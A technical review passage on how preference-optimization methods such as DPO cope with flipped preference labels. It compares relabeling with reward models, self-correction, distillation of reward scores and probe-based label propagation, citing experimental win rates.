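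Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, let the policy correct its own labels during training. Their method uses the implicit margin to estimate whether a label is right, flipped, or attached to a pair with no clear winner. It then trains mostly towards labels it judges right, against those it judges flipped, and towards a smaller margin when there is no clear winner. It uses plain DPO for the first part of training, because the margins are not yet informative.

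One experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback and compared the resulting policies with a plain DPO policy trained without added flips. On 80 prompts from the Vicuna test set, PLC-DPO won 66.9 percent of comparisons without added flips and 61.9 percent with 30 percent of the labels flipped. Under the same change, the win rate of Dr.DPO, a variant that optimizes for unfavorable versions of the data, fell from 53.1 to 33.8 percent. The win rate of ROPO, Liang and colleagues' pair-filtering method, fell only slightly, from 58.8 to 56.9 percent.

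With only 80 prompts, each of these figures has a standard error of about five points. That may be why ROPO's win rate rose from 55 to 65 percent when the flip rate went from 10 to 20 percent. Cho and colleagues didn't report results for plain DPO trained on flipped labels in this test, so the test doesn't show how much their method reduces the drop in DPO's win rate. Their table includes a method called rDPO, but they cite a different paper for it, so it may not be the correction that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed.

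A policy that judges its own labels may reverse correct ones to match a mistake it has learned. Cho and colleagues guard against this with an initial period of plain DPO and a rule that ignores uncertain corrections. When they removed both, the average win rate on four test sets fell from 59.0 to 48.9 percent, slightly below that of plain DPO. Even with both precautions, the policy is only moderately good at finding flips. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, it assigned a higher flip probability to a flipped pair than to an unflipped one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

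## Using a reward model to relabel data for direct training

DPO and two-stage RLHF differ in the network that learns from the labels, the loss that trains the policy, and the responses the policy trains on. Researchers can separate the effects of these differences by training every policy with DPO and changing only the preference pairs. If a reward model protects against flipped labels by smoothing them, DPO should also benefit from training on the reward model's labels.

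### Three training sets for the same policy

| Training set | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | From the dataset | From the annotators, including the flips |
| Relabeled | From the dataset | From a reward model trained on the raw labels |
| Fresh | Newly written by the policy | From the same reward model |

The raw and relabeled sets differ only in their labels, so the gap between their results measures the effect of the smoothing. The gap between the results for the relabeled and fresh sets measures how much training on the policy's own responses helps.

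All three sets need the same prompts and number of pairs. Fresh responses may help even when every label is right, so the researchers also have to repeat the comparison at several flip rates.

### When relabeling reduces errors

Relabeling pairs with a reward model reduces the number of wrong labels only if the model's accuracy on those pairs exceeds $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of labels that are flipped. If 25 percent of the labels on 10,000 pairs are flipped, 2,500 are wrong. Relabeling with a reward model that ranks 80 percent of the pairs correctly would cut that number to 2,000, but an accuracy of 70 percent would raise it to 3,000. The condition is hard to meet when the labels are already good, since at a flip rate of 5 percent the reward model would have to be right more than 95 percent of the time.

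Real reward models pass this test on some datasets and fail it on others. On Golden HH, the reward model of Kong and colleagues ranked 86.3 percent of held-out pairs correctly after training with 40 percent of the labels flipped. At that accuracy, relabeling would cut the share of wrong labels from 40 to about 14 percent. On HH-RLHF, a reward model of Zhang, Jing and colleagues matched 66.5 percent of the held-out labels after training with 20 percent of the labels flipped. Relabeling would then raise the share of labels that differ from the originals from 20 to 33.5 percent, although some of the original labels are wrong.

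Both figures come from pairs that the reward model had not trained on. A model that has memorized its training labels will return them, so relabeling changes nothing. Developers can avoid this by training one reward model on each half of the data and using it to label the other half, but each model then learns from half as many labels.

Reversing only the suspicious labels reduces errors if more than half of those labels are wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reversed the labels on the 20 percent of HH-RLHF pairs with the lowest average margins, and a reward model retrained on the relabeled data learned the preferences better.

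Another option is to discard the pairs on which the model and the label disagree. Das, Dhillon and colleagues call this consensus-based retraining in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024). In the example with 10,000 pairs, if the model's mistakes are independent of the flips, the label and the model are both right on 6,000 pairs and both wrong on 500, so fewer than 8 percent of the 6,500 remaining labels are wrong. However, the dataset is smaller, and memorization again undermines the method because the model then agrees with flipped labels too.

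### Why the remaining errors may do more harm

Relabeling cannot add information about the annotators' preferences, because the reward model learned those preferences from the same labels. Yet if relabeling 10,000 pairs lowers the share of flipped labels from 25 to 20 percent, the formula for effective labels gives an increase from 2,500 clean labels to 3,600. The formula is wrong here because it assumes that errors are random, whereas a reward model makes the same mistake on every similar pair.

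Suppose the reward model scores longer answers higher, and that in 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs the shorter answer is better. It labels all 2,000 wrongly and the other 8,000 correctly. About 1,500 of the raw labels for those 2,000 pairs were right, so DPO could have learned the correct ranking from the majority. After relabeling, the dataset contains fewer errors overall, but DPO learns the wrong preference for this group, with no contradicting labels to limit its margin. A correction such as rDPO doesn't help, because it needs most of the labels in the group to be correct.

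Relabeling also discards the strength of a preference. The new label records only that the six-minute egg won, regardless of whether the reward model's margin was 1.5 or 0.1.

### Relabeling without a separate reward model

If DPO does better on the relabeled set, that doesn't prove relabeling requires an explicit reward model. A DPO policy could relabel the pairs with its own implicit reward, and a second policy could train on the result. The three-way comparison therefore needs this extra run as a control.

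Das and colleagues show that retraining a model on its own predictions can work in ordinary two-class classification. They train a classifier by averaging the examples' feature vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its noisy label. They then relabel all the examples with the classifier's predictions and average again. The new labels are mostly correct for examples far from the boundary between the classes, and errors are concentrated near it. In one simulation with well-separated classes, retraining raised accuracy on new examples from 89 to 97.67 percent, but it did not help when the classes were poorly separated.

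Their theorem guarantees an improvement when the flip rate is close enough to one half and, leaving out constants, the number of labels $n$ satisfies

$$\frac{d}{(1-2\eta)^2}\log\frac{d}{(1-2\eta)^2} \;\le\; n \;\le\; \frac{d^2}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. With 1,000 features and a flip rate of 40 percent, that means between about 250,000 and 25 million labels. The result concerns a linear classifier, so these numbers don't carry over to language models, but they show that the benefit of relabeling needn't come from a different kind of network.

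The policy being trained with DPO can also be used to find unreliable labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the policy's margins to find suspicious pairs in UltraFeedback. At most half of the flagged pairs have flipped labels, so the method gives them less weight, since reversing them would not reduce errors. A Skywork reward model compared the resulting policies with a DPO policy trained without the flips. As the flip rate rose from 10 to 30 percent, plain DPO's win rate fell from 45.9 to 34.5 percent, while the reweighted version's rose from 53.4 to 55.1 percent.

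A win rate above 50 percent means that the reweighted policy beat DPO trained on clean labels, so part of its advantage is probably unrelated to the added flips. Still, the reweighted policy avoided plain DPO's decline without a separate reward model.

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trains a language model weaker than the policy on a labeled subset of the data, then uses it to label the rest. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), such labels sometimes match or surpass human labels for training a stronger policy with DPO.

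### Passing on scores instead of labels

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, keep the strength of each preference by training the policy on the reward model's scores. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \Big(\big[r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2)\big] - \big[\beta\log\rho(y_1)-\beta\log\rho(y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

The first bracket is the explicit margin between two responses, and the second is the implicit margin. If the reward model gives the six-minute answer 2.0 and the twelve-minute answer 0.5, training should move the policy's implicit margin to 1.5 and no further. The annotator's label doesn't appear in the loss, so any pair of responses can be used. The reward model can score all the pairs once, before policy training begins, and it can be larger or smaller than the policy.

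The reward model's finite scores give the policy finite target margins, which prevents the infinite margins that one-sided labels cause in DPO. But if the reward model ranks two responses in the wrong order, the target has the wrong sign, and distillation trains the policy to reproduce the mistake.

To guard against a bad reward model, Fisch and colleagues also train several and use the loss

$$\min_i\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

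The policy only has to match one of the reward models $r_i$, and the penalty, with weight $\gamma$, favors one that requires little change from the reference policy. The penalty is a KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF, so it grows when the policy assigns low probability to responses that the reference policy is likely to produce. The loss approximates the cautious goal of maximizing the improvement over the reference policy according to whichever reward model rates that improvement lowest.

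The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. An "oracle" reward model relabeled all the pairs and later judged the policies, so in effect there were no wrong labels. The researchers instead introduced a length bias by choosing seven sets of 30,000 pairs. The longer summary won 20 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the set, compared with 61 percent among all the relabeled pairs. The researchers trained PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model, with each method and tried seven settings of the method's penalty strength.

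When the longer summary won at most half the time, every method that used distillation scored significantly higher than DPO and IPO ($p<0.01$). Distilling five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60 percent of the time, distilling a single reward model did best.

IPO's target margin is also finite, but it is the same for every pair. Distillation's advantage over IPO must therefore come from the reward model's scores and not just from keeping margins finite. Plain DPO with the KL penalty but no reward model also did worse than the distillation methods.

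The implications for flipped labels are less clear. A biased selection of correct labels is a different problem from random errors, and the researchers gave the five reward models different biases because they already knew that length was the problem. When they instead combined checkpoints from one reward model's training, they saw no gain.

On the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, where the researchers added no bias, distillation made little difference. DPO won 64.2 percent of comparisons against the fine-tuned starting model, while distillation from one reward model won 65.6 percent and distillation from several won 65.8 percent. In a direct comparison, DPO and single-model distillation each won 48.2 percent of the time. These data probably already contain many labeling mistakes, so a strong smoothing effect should have been visible.

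### Relabeling 50,000 pairs with a small probe

A much simpler labeler can improve on a small dataset. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) trains a linear probe on at most 500 labeled pairs. The probe computes a weighted sum of a frozen language model's activations, the values the network computes internally. It scores both responses in each of up to 50,000 other pairs and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred.

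On held-out pairs, the probe agreed with 58 to 62 percent of the original labels in HH-RLHF, 60 to 63 percent in UltraFeedback and 75 to 80 percent in Nectar, another collection of ranked responses. The paper puts agreement between human annotators on HH-RLHF at only about 63 percent.

Galatolo and Beloucif compared two DPO policies with the same annotation budget. They trained one on 500 original labels from HH-RLHF and the other on 50,000 labels from a probe trained on the same 500. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the policies' responses to 500 prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts each policy won, and the rest were ties.

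| Base model | 500 original labels | 50,000 probe labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 28.6 | 47.0 | +18.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.6 | 38.0 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.2 | 41.2 | +11.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.4 | 33.8 | +3.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 30.4 | 27.6 | −2.8 |

Each difference has a standard error of about four points, so the probe clearly helped Qwen 14B and Llama 3B, but the other three differences are too small to distinguish from noise. When the competing policy was trained on 1,000 original labels, the probe's policy still won more often for four of the five models. When the competing policy was trained on 2,500, the probe's policy lost more often than it won for all five.

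This crossover is close to what the effective-label formula predicts. If the probe had flipped 40 percent of the original labels at random, its 50,000 labels would be as informative as 2,000 original ones. The match may be a coincidence, since the probe's errors are systematic. Any information in its labels beyond the original 500 must come from what the language model learned before the probe was trained.

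Galatolo and Beloucif also trained policies on random labels and on all 50,000 original labels. They tested DPO, IPO, CPO (a contrastive method) and KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. For each method, they compared the policy trained on probe labels with each alternative in 15 settings, one for each combination of three datasets and five models. The table counts the settings in which the policy with probe labels won more comparisons than it lost.

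| Method | Beat random labels | Beat 50,000 original labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| IPO | 3 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| CPO | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| KTO | 15 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that noisy labels harm DPO but that IPO tolerates them. The random-label control casts doubt on this, because IPO did worse with probe labels than with random ones in all ten runs on Nectar and UltraFeedback. This suggests that IPO wasn't learning well from the probe labels. Perhaps its updates damaged the policy, and random labels did less damage because their effects partly cancelled out. All four methods used the same learning rate, which may have been a poor choice for IPO.

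For Llama 3B with IPO on HH-RLHF, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on probe labels to both alternatives, whereas the automatic judge had preferred both alternatives to it. The human evaluation had only 250 comparisons, split among six such tests, so this conflict remains unresolved.

DPO learned something from the probe's labels but always did better with 50,000 original labels. Label smoothing narrowed the gap for the smallest model on HH-RLHF. With strong smoothing, that model lost 32.8 percent of comparisons against the policy trained on original labels, down from 63 percent, but most of the avoided losses became ties, and wins rose only from 17 to 24.6 percent.

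A probe differs from a full reward model, whose training ordinarily adjusts the whole network and usually uses far more than 500 labels. The researchers also fine-tuned a classifier, which is closer to a reward model, on the same 500 labels. It was more accurate than the probe on Nectar (85.5 versus 75.3 percent), but less accurate on UltraFeedback and slightly less accurate on HH-RLHF. The experiment also doesn't measure how well a probe smooths flipped labels, because the researchers didn't flip any and the probe never saw the original labels of the 50,000 pairs.

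### Labeling fresh responses

The $1-\eta$ threshold does not apply to pairs of fresh responses, because they have no human labels to replace. A reward model that is 70 percent accurate can still provide useful labels for them.

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares training on the original human pairs with training on two kinds of new pairs labeled by a reward model. The reward model had 11 billion parameters and was trained on the human pairs. Its preferences matched 73 percent of held-out labels on Reddit summaries and 70 percent on the helpfulness data. For the first kind of pair, it labeled responses sampled from the fine-tuned model. For the second, it first filtered 64 such responses down to eight, accepting each with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest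 score among the remaining candidates. The accepted responses approximate samples from the ideal RLHF policy.

The table shows results, in percent, for three 770-million-parameter policies trained with DPO's loss. PaLM 2-L, a larger Google model, compared each policy's responses with reference texts, and human raters chose the best of the three policies' responses.

| Training pairs | Summaries, PaLM 2-L | Summaries, humans | Helpfulness, PaLM 2-L | Helpfulness, humans |
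|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 67.7 | 21 | 24.0 | 15 |
| Fresh, unfiltered | 69.0 | 10 | 39.6 | 22 |
| Fresh, filtered | 71.9 | 48 | 41.0 | 31 |

Fresh pairs improved results most on helpfulness. On summaries, human raters chose the policy trained on unfiltered fresh pairs half as often as the policy trained on human pairs, although PaLM 2-L rated the fresh-pair policy slightly higher. Filtering the fresh pairs improved the resulting policy by both measures.

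Part of the gain might come from the reward model being much larger than the policy, because its labels could carry information that the small policy lacked. When Liu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter policy, the gain from filtered fresh pairs shrank to one point on summaries but was still 17 points on helpfulness. Even this comparison changes more than the responses and their labels, because the prompts for the fresh pairs came from a different dataset.

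Swamy and colleagues controlled more of these differences. They trained a reward model from the same checkpoint and on the same summary comparisons as the DPO policy, and used it to label new responses for online DPO. They kept all other training settings the same. GPT-4o chose the online policies' summaries more often than the offline policies'. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second epoch on the human pairs did.

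Neither experiment trains on the original pairs relabeled by the reward model, so the gains could come from smoother labels, fresh responses or both. Adding that run would take little extra compute, because the reward model already exists and would only have to score the original pairs once before another round of DPO. The experiments also don't add flipped labels.
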